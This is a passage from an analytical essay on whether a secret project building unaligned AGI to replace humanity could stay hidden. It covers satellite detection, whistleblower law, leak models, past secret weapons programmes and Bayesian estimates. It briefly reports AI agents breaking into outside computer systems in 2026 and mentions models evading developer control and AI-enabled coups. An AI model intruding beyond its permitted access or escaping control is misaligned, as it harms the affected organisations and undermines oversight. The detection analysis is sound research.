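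Differences would be more likely to appear in the data and code, for example in whether the developers trained the model to accept correction. The system that Baker and colleagues propose would let inspectors establish which models, data and code a developer had used, and then test them. Inspectors with that access might notice that a developer had not tried to keep its AI under control. They would still have to decide whether the developer opposed human control or was merely careless, and careless developers are surely more common.

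If a dedicated project built its own site for 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, today's sources would probably reveal it at least nine times in ten. At around 10,000, the chance may be close to even, since analysts can recognise such a site in satellite images but might not think to look there. At 1,000, it is perhaps one in ten. These are rough judgements, and a project that rented its computing power would be harder to notice at every size.

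The same sources would almost certainly not reveal a project's aim, whatever its size. Suppose researchers found an unexplained 75 MW data centre. That is the average capacity of the 137 American cryptocurrency mines, so they would probably suspect a mine first, and then a cloud company or an unannounced AI start-up. Even if they confirmed that the site was training a large AI model, they would have no more reason to suspect successionists than they have with any other AI company. To learn more, they would have to find someone who worked there.

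## What insiders, reporters and intelligence services can reveal, and how long it takes

People who work on a project can report its purpose, which satellites and chip records cannot show. They hear how the founder explains the work when no customers are present, and they see which experiments get funded. A safety researcher who thought managers were neglecting human control of the AI could ask them why.

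Besides current staff, former employees, investors, spouses and people who turned down a job may have heard the project's aim. The last group matters because its members have already chosen not to take part. If a founder tells candidates the aim and one in three accepts, hiring 50 staff leaves another 100 people who know the aim and rejected it.

Even an insider who knows a project's aim needs a reason to speak, somewhere to take the information and someone who will believe it.

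### What whistleblower laws cover

Until recently, American law gave little help to insiders who wanted to speak out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report law-breaking, while the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. Someone who discovered a plan to replace humanity would have the same problem, because no statute seems to forbid such a plan.

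California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It bars the frontier developers it covers from punishing certain employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably exclude an engineer who builds data pipelines.

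The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control. An employee would have a strong case with documents showing that the company was training a model to escape from people, but a weak one if they had only heard the founder say that machines deserve the planet, because that remark expresses a hope rather than a specific danger. The wording also fits deliberate builders badly, because a model that its developer sets free on purpose does not obviously evade that developer's control. Killings it then carried out without human oversight would still count.

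In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel through which people with a professional connection to a model provider can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. EU law has protected people who use it from retaliation since August 2026. Wanting AI to replace humanity is not itself a breach, but developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. A company that wanted to lose control of its model could hardly meet that duty honestly, so an insider could report the breach and mention the motive.

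The United States still has no federal law of this kind. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 and sent it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is not yet clear what the party will do about AI.

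The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would also stop employers from using a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Such agreements discourage AI employees from coming forward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the wording about appropriate responses, because an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. A company that was trying to build unaligned AGI could publish a safety policy and say that it had responded.

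Gitau and colleagues also find that the bill omits many outside evaluators, who test models under agreements between their own organisation and the developer. The bill also does not protect people who report breaches of state law, so telling federal officials that a company was violating SB 53 would not by itself qualify someone for protection. That could change if Congress made the state rules federal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House package that would do this for the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though none of the package's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

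As of December 2026, insiders can safely report a lawful but alarming aim only if they can tie it to a danger or a breach. A safety employee with documents at a large Californian developer is in the best position to do so. An engineer at a small, self-funded laboratory whose only evidence is a remembered conversation has almost no protection, and a project dedicated to unaligned AGI is more likely to resemble the small laboratory.

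None of these channels pays anyone for a report. Scher suggests that governments looking for secret AI projects under a treaty should copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Money might persuade someone who did not care much about the project's aim, but it would do little to persuade a convinced successionist.

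### Taking the story to a reporter

People without legal protection can still go to a reporter, as employees have often done. Reporters can also start from a public document or a rumour and look for someone to confirm it. *Forbes* found out who was behind the Beff Jezos account, but journalists did not notice the papers for Anthony Levandowski's AI church until they had been public for about two years.

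A leak does not always change what people believe. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives the example of Lloyd Jowers, who confessed to a small role in the killing of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed with him, but the government dismissed the story and the media paid little attention. Hagen uses the case to argue that confessions alone rarely settle such questions, partly because so many are dubious. He does not argue that Jowers was telling the truth. A secret can also leak without spreading, as when someone confides in a husband or a friend who tells no one else.

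If an engineer told a newspaper that her boss wanted AI to replace humanity, an editor might treat the boss as another eccentric, because several well-known people already say something similar. She would need plans, messages or training code to show that replacing humanity was the project's purpose. But rival companies and campaigners would be eager to follow up the story, so it would probably not be dropped for lack of interest.

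### Grimes's leak model

How long a secret lasts should depend partly on how many people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put this into a formula to test popular conspiracy theories. He treats leaks as rare, independent events and assumes that a single leak exposes the whole conspiracy. Suppose N people know the secret, each has a chance q of giving it away in any one year, and t years pass. Then:

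chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − q)^N]) ≈ 1 − exp(−Nqt)

The shorter version works when Nq is small. (Grimes writes p for the leak rate, but p already stands for the prior here.)

To estimate q, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after penicillin had made the study indefensible. Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI about six years after he began warning his superiors. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the equation for the smallest q consistent with that assumption.

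| Case | People Grimes counted | Years hidden | Leak rate q, per person per year | Chance of exposure for 50 people over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 0.1% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 0.1% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 6% |

The last column applies his formula to a small AI laboratory. At the lowest rate, 50 × 5 × 0.00000409 is about 0.001, so the laboratory has about one chance in a thousand of being exposed from within. At that rate, the silence of insiders is almost no evidence that a group of this size doesn't exist.

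But Grimes chose the lowest rate to show that even very discreet conspirators could not have faked the moon landings. He counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as conspirators. A low rate strengthens his argument because it favours the conspirators, but it weakens an argument that a small laboratory could stay secret, because it assumes from the start that secrecy is easy.

Even for medium-sized groups, the result depends heavily on the choice of rate. Grimes writes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. At his lowest rate, however, 1,000 people have only a 2% chance of exposure over five years, and the chance would take about 170 years to reach 50%. At the FBI rate, the five-year chance is 66%.

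Grimes later corrected the formula for groups whose size changes in *Correction* (2016). For a small group, the corrected version roughly adds up the years that each person has known the secret. A laboratory that grows steadily from 10 people to 90 over five years accumulates 250 person-years, the same as one that stays at 50 for five years. Grimes applied the model to COVID-19 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), but took the leak rate from the earlier paper, so the 2021 paper does not confirm that rate.

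### Problems with the leak rate

Hagen's main objection is that all three secrets in Grimes's sample came out. Nobody can list the secrets that never did, and if there are many, the true leak rate is lower than the sample suggests. Grimes accepts that his sample may be biased in this way, but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate for it.

Grimes's estimates of how often people leak may well be too low, because he counted entire institutions. For PRISM, he used the NSA's whole staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. Dividing one leak among so many people makes the estimated chance that any one of them leaks very low. For the FBI case, he used 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Replacing 500 with 28 raises q, the yearly chance that any one person leaks, to about 4,400 in a million, which gives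 a group of 50 a 63% chance of exposure over five years. That figure isn't reliable either, since Whitehurst exposed problems well beyond hair analysis. But the estimates for a group of 50 range from 0.1% to 63%, which is too wide to support a conclusion about a group that size.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's criticism that none of the three men was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst worked at the institutions concerned, found out what was going on and objected. A conspiracy inside a large organisation has many such people nearby. A laboratory where everybody shares the aim might have none, and Grimes's cases would then be weak evidence about it. A founder can get some of the same protection in a bigger company by telling only a few people. Fletcher Prouty, who liaised between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s, described how planners divided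 up secret operations so that one leak would reveal little.

The Tuskegee researchers kept the truth from their patients but published their results in medical journals while the study was running. Any doctor could have read them, yet it still took 25 years for an insider's complaint to cause a scandal. A successionist project could go unrecognised in a similar way if its founder's views were in print but nobody connected them with the company's work.

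The philosopher Charles Pigden, quoted in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. If a defectible conspiracy is said to have existed for a long time and nobody has defected, there is reason to doubt that it exists.

A successionist laboratory is hard to classify by this test. Believers who left and exposed it would lose their friends and their work, and perhaps face a lawsuit, but they would gain fame. If they had changed their minds, they might also think they were saving their own families, a motive nobody at the NSA could have had for exposing PRISM. Small movements built around a doctrine tend to quarrel, AI researchers change jobs often, and many successionists enjoy explaining their views in public. Grimes recognises that the leak rate depends on how invested the members are, and adds that even devoted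 ones can give a secret away by accident. The rate for a small group of believers is therefore probably well above his lowest figure. It may also exceed his FBI figure, which is low because he counted the whole forensic staff.

### How long secret programmes have lasted

Real programmes are a rougher but more useful guide than the formula. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts four clear cases since 1991 in which other countries uncovered a secret nuclear effort: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The table adds the Soviet biological weapons programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and its starting dates are approximate.

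| Programme | Began | Hidden for about | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 16 years from Western governments, 19 from the public | A defecting institute director |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 1982 | 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspectors |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | 1985 | 17 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical weapons | 1990 | 5 years | Soil samples and a newspaper report |
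| North Korean uranium enrichment | Late 1990s | 5 years | American intelligence |
| Syrian reactor | 2001 | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its own programme under the cover of Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The argument continued until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

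So Western governments had known about some of the buildings for years without being sure what they were for. If 30,000 people knew the purpose, Grimes's lowest rate would give an 84% chance of exposure within 16 years, so the Soviet case is compatible with that rate. But unlike employees of an American start-up, those people lived in a police state that severely punished disclosure.

In Iran, too, finding a facility did not establish its purpose. After the exiles revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, governments argued for years over whether Iran meant to build a bomb, because centrifuges can also make fuel for power stations.

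Aum Shinrikyo is the closest match to a dedicated project. It was a private group with an apocalyptic doctrine, plenty of money and several scientists among its members. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached openly about a coming Armageddon and stood for parliament in 1990. That year his followers also began trying to make biological weapons, but failed. They later turned to the nerve gas sarin and released it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. Police did not immediately connect the attack with the cult.

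Neighbours of Aum's compound complained of foul smells in the summer of 1994, and police later found traces of sarin by-products in the soil. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the find on 1 January 1995. Police were preparing a large raid when cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. American intelligence officials told the Senate later that year that they had not been watching the group, although it had an office in New York.

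Outsiders could read Aum's doctrine but did not know about its weapons. A successionist laboratory would more likely have visible equipment and a hidden aim. In both cases, someone has to connect what the group believes with what it is building, and legal protection for private beliefs makes officials reluctant to try. Aum had also broken many laws and its chemicals smelled, while training a model is legal and leaves no residue in the soil. Judging by this comparison, a successionist laboratory could stay hidden for longer than five years.

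Exposure can also come too late to matter. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. The newspaper report about Aum appeared 11 weeks before the subway attack and did not prevent it.

### What intelligence services add

Intelligence services can recruit people inside a project, intercept messages and follow money. Scher suggests that under an international ban they could also look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, interview researchers and those close to them, and run sting operations to catch people willing to join a forbidden project. Without a ban, most successionists are citizens doing something legal, and American rules do not let the FBI investigate people solely for their opinions.

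Intelligence services would also need a reason to look at one laboratory among many. Several of their best sources on weapons programmes, including Pasechnik, came forward unprompted, so the willingness of insiders matters even when a government has large resources for spying.

A government that finds a project may keep the discovery secret. Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with Soviet leaders before the public heard much about it. Israel had photographs from inside the Syrian reactor by early 2007 and bombed it that September, but American officials did not publish the evidence until April 2008. An intelligence service might therefore already know of a dedicated project that the public has not heard of. Officials would have less reason to keep quiet about a private company than about a foreign state they were negotiating with, but they might still want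 to protect a source.

Human sources can also be wrong. An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion, but he later admitted he had made it up.

### Iraq in 2003 and the opposite mistake

Iraq is also the best-known case in which officials treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. They had reason to be suspicious because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from inspectors in the 1980s. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections, some at sites that Western intelligence services had suggested, but found no banned stockpiles. Many American analysts took this to mean that the Iraqis were good at hiding them. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical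 and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

The earlier deception justified a high prior and a lower estimate of how much each inspection would find. But each visit that found nothing at a suspected site should still have lowered the analysts' probability, at least slightly, just as the absence of sabotage should have lowered Earl Warren's. Someone who interviewed a dozen former employees of an AI company, heard nothing about replacing humanity, and concluded that the company kept its secrets well would be making the analysts' mistake.

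### The programmes that nobody found

Any list of past cases leaves out programmes that nobody ever exposed. South Africa's nuclear weapons programme came close to being one of them. The country built six bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993. Other governments had suspected it since the 1970s, but the public might have waited much longer for confirmation if he had said nothing.

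Programmes that never came to light can't be counted, which makes exposure look faster and more certain than it is. Half of the six programmes in the table became public within about eight years. If another six started at similar times and have never been exposed, the share falls to a quarter. The same problem affects Allison and Herzog's estimate of how often states start secret programmes, which relies partly on four discoveries over 34 years. Those discoveries amount to about 0.12 a year, or 0.06 without the two programmes that began before 1991, but the true rate would be higher if other programmes escaped discovery.

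International nuclear inspectors, who have a legal right to enter declared sites and count the material there, aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. No inspector has a comparable right to question an AI laboratory's staff about its purpose.

### How quickly AI companies' secrets come out

In 2026, models belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke into outside computer systems, and the public generally learned of these intrusions three to four months after they began. For instance, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The companies did not know about some of the intrusions at first.

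The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came out faster. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before anyone could say who had done it. Four days later, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

These were accidents rather than hidden aims. They left traces on other people's computers, and once the companies found out, they had to answer to customers and regulators. No victim can discover a founder's private purpose in a server log, so it would probably take at least about three or four months to come out. The programmes in the table, which states and a violent cult worked hard to hide, are a better guide to the longest it might take.

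For a committed group of 50, about a 10% chance that an insider would expose the aim within five years seems reasonable. This implies about 420 leaks per million people per year, roughly 100 times Grimes's lowest rate and a tenth of the rate from counting only the FBI's hair analysts. At the same rate, a group that started a year ago would have had only a 2% chance of exposure, and a larger company in which 300 people knew the aim would have a 47% chance over five years. The estimate for the small group could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. None of these figures includes the chance that a founder's own posts or talks would reveal the aim.

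## Calculating how much the silence should change one's estimate

Nobody has measured how often outsiders discover projects like these, so every input to the calculations below is illustrative. The detection probabilities are rough judgements about how likely buildings, founders and insiders are to reveal a project. Readers who disagree with a probability can substitute their own and redo the arithmetic.

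### Four kinds of builder

The table uses the same 10% prior for all four kinds of builder, so only detection differs. As before, d is the chance that outsiders notice the project multiplied by the chance that they then recognise its aim.

| Builder | Noticed × aim recognised | d | Estimate after silence | If d is low | If d is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or billion-dollar effort | 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.8% | 8.4% (d = 0.18) | 3.0% (d = 0.72) |
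| Funded company | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 | 6.6% | 8.6% (d = 0.15) | 3.9% (d = 0.63) |
| Group inside a frontier laboratory | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | 8.6% | 9.7% (d = 0.03) | 6.3% (d = 0.40) |
| Small group using open-weight models | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 9.8% (d = 0.02) | 7.2% (d = 0.30) |

A billion-dollar effort needs a site so large that outsiders would have about a 90% chance of noticing it. If 300 of its staff know the aim, the leak rate suggested earlier gives a 47% chance that one of them exposes that aim within five years. The founder's own posts would raise that chance and strict secrecy between departments would lower it, so 50% is a reasonable guess.

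That guess is too high for a secretive state, since the Soviet Union hid the purpose of its biological weapons institutes from Western governments for 16 years. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early nuclear safeguards inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the states concerned all gave up or were found out before they had a weapon. No inspectors look for AGI programmes. If outsiders would recognise a state's aim only one time in five, d falls to 0.18 and the estimate after silence is 8.4%. The 0.45 figure is therefore an estimate for a large private company.

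Journalists and researchers would notice most funded companies, because these companies raise money and hire people. Baum's 2017 search found 93% of the AGI projects with roughly 15 to 30 staff that researchers later knew had been active. A company's aim is harder to learn than its existence. Suppose the founder's statements would reveal the aim one time in three, and insiders would expose it one time in ten. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (2/3 × 9/10), or 0.4.

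Outsiders can see a frontier laboratory but not a group inside it. Colleagues might notice the group's odd experiments, but the laboratory could deal with the matter privately, so a 0.3 probability that the public would notice anything seems generous. That probability may fall as AI does more of the work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI systems could develop weapons for a small group without human workers who might report it, and using AI to do the group's research would remove potential witnesses in the same way.

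Baum found about 46% of the smallest projects, but many of those had websites and wanted attention. A group that kept quiet would be much harder to find, so the chance of finding one is set at 0.2. At the suggested leak rate, a group of five has only a 1% chance of being exposed from inside over five years, so recognising its aim depends almost entirely on what its members write or say in public.

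The ranges between the low and high guesses overlap, so even the order of the four builders is uncertain. At a prior of 10%, each extra 0.1 of d lowers the estimate by about one percentage point. Moving d from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the estimate by about a tenth, from 9.1% to 8.2%, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the estimate, from 2.2% to 1.1%.

Equal priors are useful for comparison but unrealistic. The earlier estimates were about 5% for a dedicated project of any size and about 1% for a serious one. Suppose the 5% consists of 1% for a billion-dollar effort, 1% for a funded company, 1% for a group inside a laboratory and 2% for a small group, and that at most one of them exists. Multiplying each by its chance of staying hidden gives 0.55%, 0.64%, 0.85% and 1.8%, a total of 3.84%. The 95% for no project stays the same, so the silence lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.84 / 98.84, or 3.9%.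 The low values of d give 4.6% and the high values give 2.7%.

The silence therefore removes about a fifth of the probability in the central case, as would a single d of 0.23. With the same mix of builders, someone whose prior was 1% would end at 0.8%, and someone whose prior was 30% would end at 25%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 30, so they should spend most of their time on why their priors differ.

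### When several projects may exist

Bayes' rule as used so far treats the question as whether one project exists. If there might be several, the natural model is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when they happen independently at some average rate. Let m be the average number of dedicated projects in worlds like ours. The probability of exactly n projects is then

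e^(−m) × m^n / n!

Suppose that the public learns of each project with chance d, independently of the others. Write k for the number known and h for the number hidden, so that n = k + h. Given n projects, the probability that exactly k of them are known is

[(k + h)! / (k! h!)] × d^k × (1 − d)^h

Multiplying the two expressions cancels the (k + h)!. Splitting m^n into m^k × m^h, and e^(−m) into e^(−md) × e^(−m(1 − d)), gives the joint probability of k known and h hidden projects:

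[e^(−md) × (md)^k / k!] × [e^(−m(1 − d)) × (m(1 − d))^h / h!]

Since k appears only in the left bracket and h only in the right, the numbers of known and hidden projects are independent, and the number of hidden projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(1 − d). For example, if m is 2 and d is 0.5, the chance of at least one hidden project is 63%, whether the public knows of no projects or three.

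This is consistent with the earlier calculation. With the same figures, silence raises the probability that no project exists at all from 14% to 37%, because it rules out every case in which a project is known. But silence can change the estimate of hidden projects only by changing the estimate of m.

In practice nobody knows m. One way to express the uncertainty is an exponential prior with a mean of 1, which gives each value of m a density of e^(−m), so that small values are the most likely. The probability of no project is e^(−m) for a given m. Averaging it over the prior gives

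∫ e^(−m) × e^(−m) dm = 1/2

The probability of silence is e^(−md) for a given m, and its average is

∫ e^(−md) × e^(−m) dm = 1 / (1 + d)

Silence is certain when no project exists, so Bayes' rule divides the first result by the second:

P(no project, given silence) = (1/2) / [1 / (1 + d)] = (1 + d) / 2

If d is 0.1, the probability that no project exists rises from 50% to 55%. If d is 0.8, it rises to 90%.

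Most of the second increase does not come from learning about m. Before anyone checks whether any projects are known, the probability that none is hidden is 1 / (2 − d), which is already 83% when d is 0.8, because four projects in five would be public. Silence then raises it to 90% by lowering the average value of m from 1 to 0.56. When d is 0.1, silence raises the probability only from 53% to 55%.

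An exponential prior with a mean of 1 gives a 50% chance of at least one project, far above the 5% suggested earlier. A mean of 1/19 gives exactly 5%. With a d of 0.23, silence then lowers the probability of at least one project to 3.8%, almost the same as the 3.9% from the simpler calculation. The Poisson model makes a meaningful difference only for people who think several projects are likely.

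Allison and Herzog use the same multiplication for nuclear weapons. They multiply the yearly rate of secret attempts by the chance that each escapes detection, then add up the results over time. With 0.1 attempts a year and a 90% chance of detecting each one, there would be an average of 0.3 undetected attempts over 30 years. This figure is an average number of attempts and can exceed 1, although they call it a probability. Under a Poisson model, it implies a 26% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

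The model also assumes that projects begin independently, but successionist projects may not. One persuasive manifesto could inspire several groups, and a failed group could split into two. Detections could also be correlated, since a scandal about one project would lead reporters to look for others.

### Methods that fail together

The easiest way to overestimate d is to assume that several detection methods fail for unrelated reasons. If three methods each detect half of all projects and are independent, a project has a one in eight chance of escaping all three. d is then 0.875, and finding no projects lowers a prior of 10% to 1.4%. *Combining information from surveys of several species* uses this multiplication to judge whether a parasitic tapeworm was absent from Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway. Samples from different animal species can plausibly miss a parasite for different reasons.

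Now suppose that some share u of projects is beyond the reach of every method, and that each method detects a share c of the rest. With k independent methods,

d = (1 − u) × [1 − (1 − c)^k]

If 40% of projects are out of reach, each method must detect five-sixths of the others to have the same overall success rate of one half. The three methods together then give a d of 0.60, and the prior of 10% falls only to 4.3%. More methods cannot raise d above 1 − u, however good they are.

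The ways of finding an AGI project's building, such as permits and satellite images, are fairly independent of each other, but the ways of learning its aim are much less so. A founder who keeps the aim out of the mission statement will probably also keep it out of interviews, questionnaires and government forms, so finding no mention of it in all four is only slightly stronger evidence that the project has no such aim than finding no mention in one.

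Polio in Nigeria shows how much this can matter. Most infected people have no symptoms, so health workers look for the virus by testing children with sudden paralysis and by sampling wastewater. By early 2016 nobody had detected wild polio in the country for well over a year, and officials were close to declaring it gone. One group of modellers, using data up to March 2015, put the probability of elimination at 84%. They also calculated that if the virus survived, there was a more than 99% chance that somebody would detect a case by the end of 2015. On those figures, if nobody detected a case by then, the chance that the virus was still there would be at most 0.2%.

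In July 2016, wild poliovirus reappeared in Nigeria in four patients and four healthy contacts, all in the north-eastern state of Borno. Earlier modellers had allowed for imperfect surveillance only with a crude nationwide adjustment. But a virus can survive for a long time in a district where surveillance is poor, and another month without reported cases there adds little evidence that it is gone, because surveillance mostly fails for the same reasons as the month before.

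*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of detection separately for each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas. After 23 months of the same silence, it put the probability that the country was free of the virus at 85%. That left a 15% chance of a hidden virus, a much better warning than the earlier 0.2%. For the longer silence from 2016 to 2020 it calculated 98%, and this time the virus had in fact gone. Two outcomes are too few to show that the new percentages are accurate, and the model still treats paralysis reports and wastewater samples as independent.

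### How quickly old silence loses its value

A thorough search can show only that no project existed at the time of the search. Suppose researchers searched perfectly in 2020 and found nothing, and a new dedicated project has had a 1% chance of starting each year since. If nobody has looked again, the probability that one exists after six years is 5.9%, or 16.7% if the yearly chance is 3%.

Epidemiologists have worked out how to combine new searches with this decay. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) studied how confident Australia could be that it was free of polio, starting from a neutral 50%. If one person in 100,000 had polio, each month of testing paralysed children would have about an 8% chance of detecting it. The virus might also have arrived from abroad in any month.

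Let s be the chance of detection in one period and i the chance of a new arrival. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of infection, and the possibility of a new arrival then raises it again. If i is smaller than s, these changes eventually cancel out, and the probability of infection before each search settles at i/s. After each search, the probability of being free is

(1 − i/s) / (1 − i)

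With their average values of 0.084 for s and 0.0028 for i, this gives 96.9%. In their full simulation, confidence rose to about 97% after five years without a case and 97.8% after ten, then stayed there for the next ten. If only one person in a million was infected, the monthly chance of detection fell to 0.9%, and five years without a case raised confidence only from 50% to 56.5%. In that case, with the same average rate of arrival, confidence that started at 95% would have fallen to about 85% after five years without a case, because such weak testing can't offset the chance of a new arrival.

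The chance of a new arrival can matter just as much. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* assesses 22 years of checks that never found the bacterium in an island's koalas. If an outbreak would infect only 1% of the animals, the probability that the population is free of the bacterium is 96.5% with a 1% yearly chance of introduction, but 38.9% with a 20% chance. If an outbreak would infect 5%, and so be easier to detect, the probability is 96.7% even with a 20% chance of introduction.

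For AGI, suppose that a dedicated project has a 10% chance of becoming known in any year, or 41% over five years, which is close to the figures for the two larger kinds of builder. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a new project starts, and projects continue until somebody exposes them, the probability of a hidden project settles at 9.1%, and more years without a discovery will not lower it further. Raising the yearly chance of detection to 20% would lower that probability to 4.0%, and raising it to 50% would lower it to 1.0%.

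The calculation should also include only years in which someone could have afforded the attempt, because silence before then is no evidence about whether a project exists now. If falling costs put such a project within reach only two years ago, any existing project has faced at most two years of possible exposure. With a 10% chance of exposure per year, d is then 0.19, which lowers a prior of 10% to 8.3%. Counting ten years of silence would wrongly give a d of 0.65 and an estimate of 3.7%.

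### The rule of three

Doctors have a quick way to interpret a trial in which nothing went wrong. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, the true rate is probably below 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this rule of three in 1983, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in medical journals back to 1975. It comes from asking how common a side effect could be while still having a 5% chance of never appearing. If the true rate is q, the chance of no cases among n patients is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

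n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so q ≈ 3/n when q is small

A trial of 1,500 patients without a single case therefore puts the upper limit at one in 500.

This calculation may be misleading when applied to AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active ones in 2020, and none said that it wanted to replace humanity. Three divided by 72 is about 4%, which would suggest that fewer than one project in 24 is dedicated to unaligned AGI.

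That conclusion assumes that the researchers would have recognised every dedicated project among the 72. If they would have recognised only a share r, the chance of finding none is (1 − qr)^n and the limit becomes 3/(nr). It rises to about 8% if r is a half and 42% if r is a tenth. Only about three of 45 company projects disclosed a profit motive in their stated goals. If successionist projects disclosed their aim as rarely, the limit would be above 60%.

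The rule's 60% is an upper limit on the share of AGI projects that could be secretly successionist. The silence alone excludes only rates above that limit, so it is weak evidence. Other evidence, such as how few people hold successionist views, makes high rates such as 60% implausible.

*Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's population reports on whether they were burgled and nobody was, burglary must be rare. If only 10% reports and nobody was burgled, that is much weaker evidence that burglary is rare. Reviewers who follow the framework in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* ask how thoroughly a trial's staff looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before drawing conclusions from a finding of no harm.

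The same adjustment applies to the number of projects in the Poisson model. If there are m projects on average and each has a probability d of being detected, the probability of silence is e^(−md), which falls to 5% when md is about 3. At that level, silence rules out averages above 3.3 projects if d is 0.9, but only averages above 15 if d is 0.2.

### What better monitoring would add

Better monitoring could make future silence more informative, but the improvement needed depends on the builder. The next table again uses the 10% prior and compares the present estimates with two ideal cases, each of which improves only one of the two parts of d.

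| Builder | Today | If outsiders noticed every project | If outsiders recognised the aim of every project they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or billion-dollar effort | 5.8% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Funded company | 6.6% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Group inside a frontier laboratory | 8.6% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Small group using open-weight models | 9.1% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

Perfect satellite surveillance would add almost nothing to what we can infer about the largest projects, because outsiders would notice most of them without it. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely even to show which data centres are used for AI. Getting better at recognising small groups' aims has little value until somebody can find those groups.

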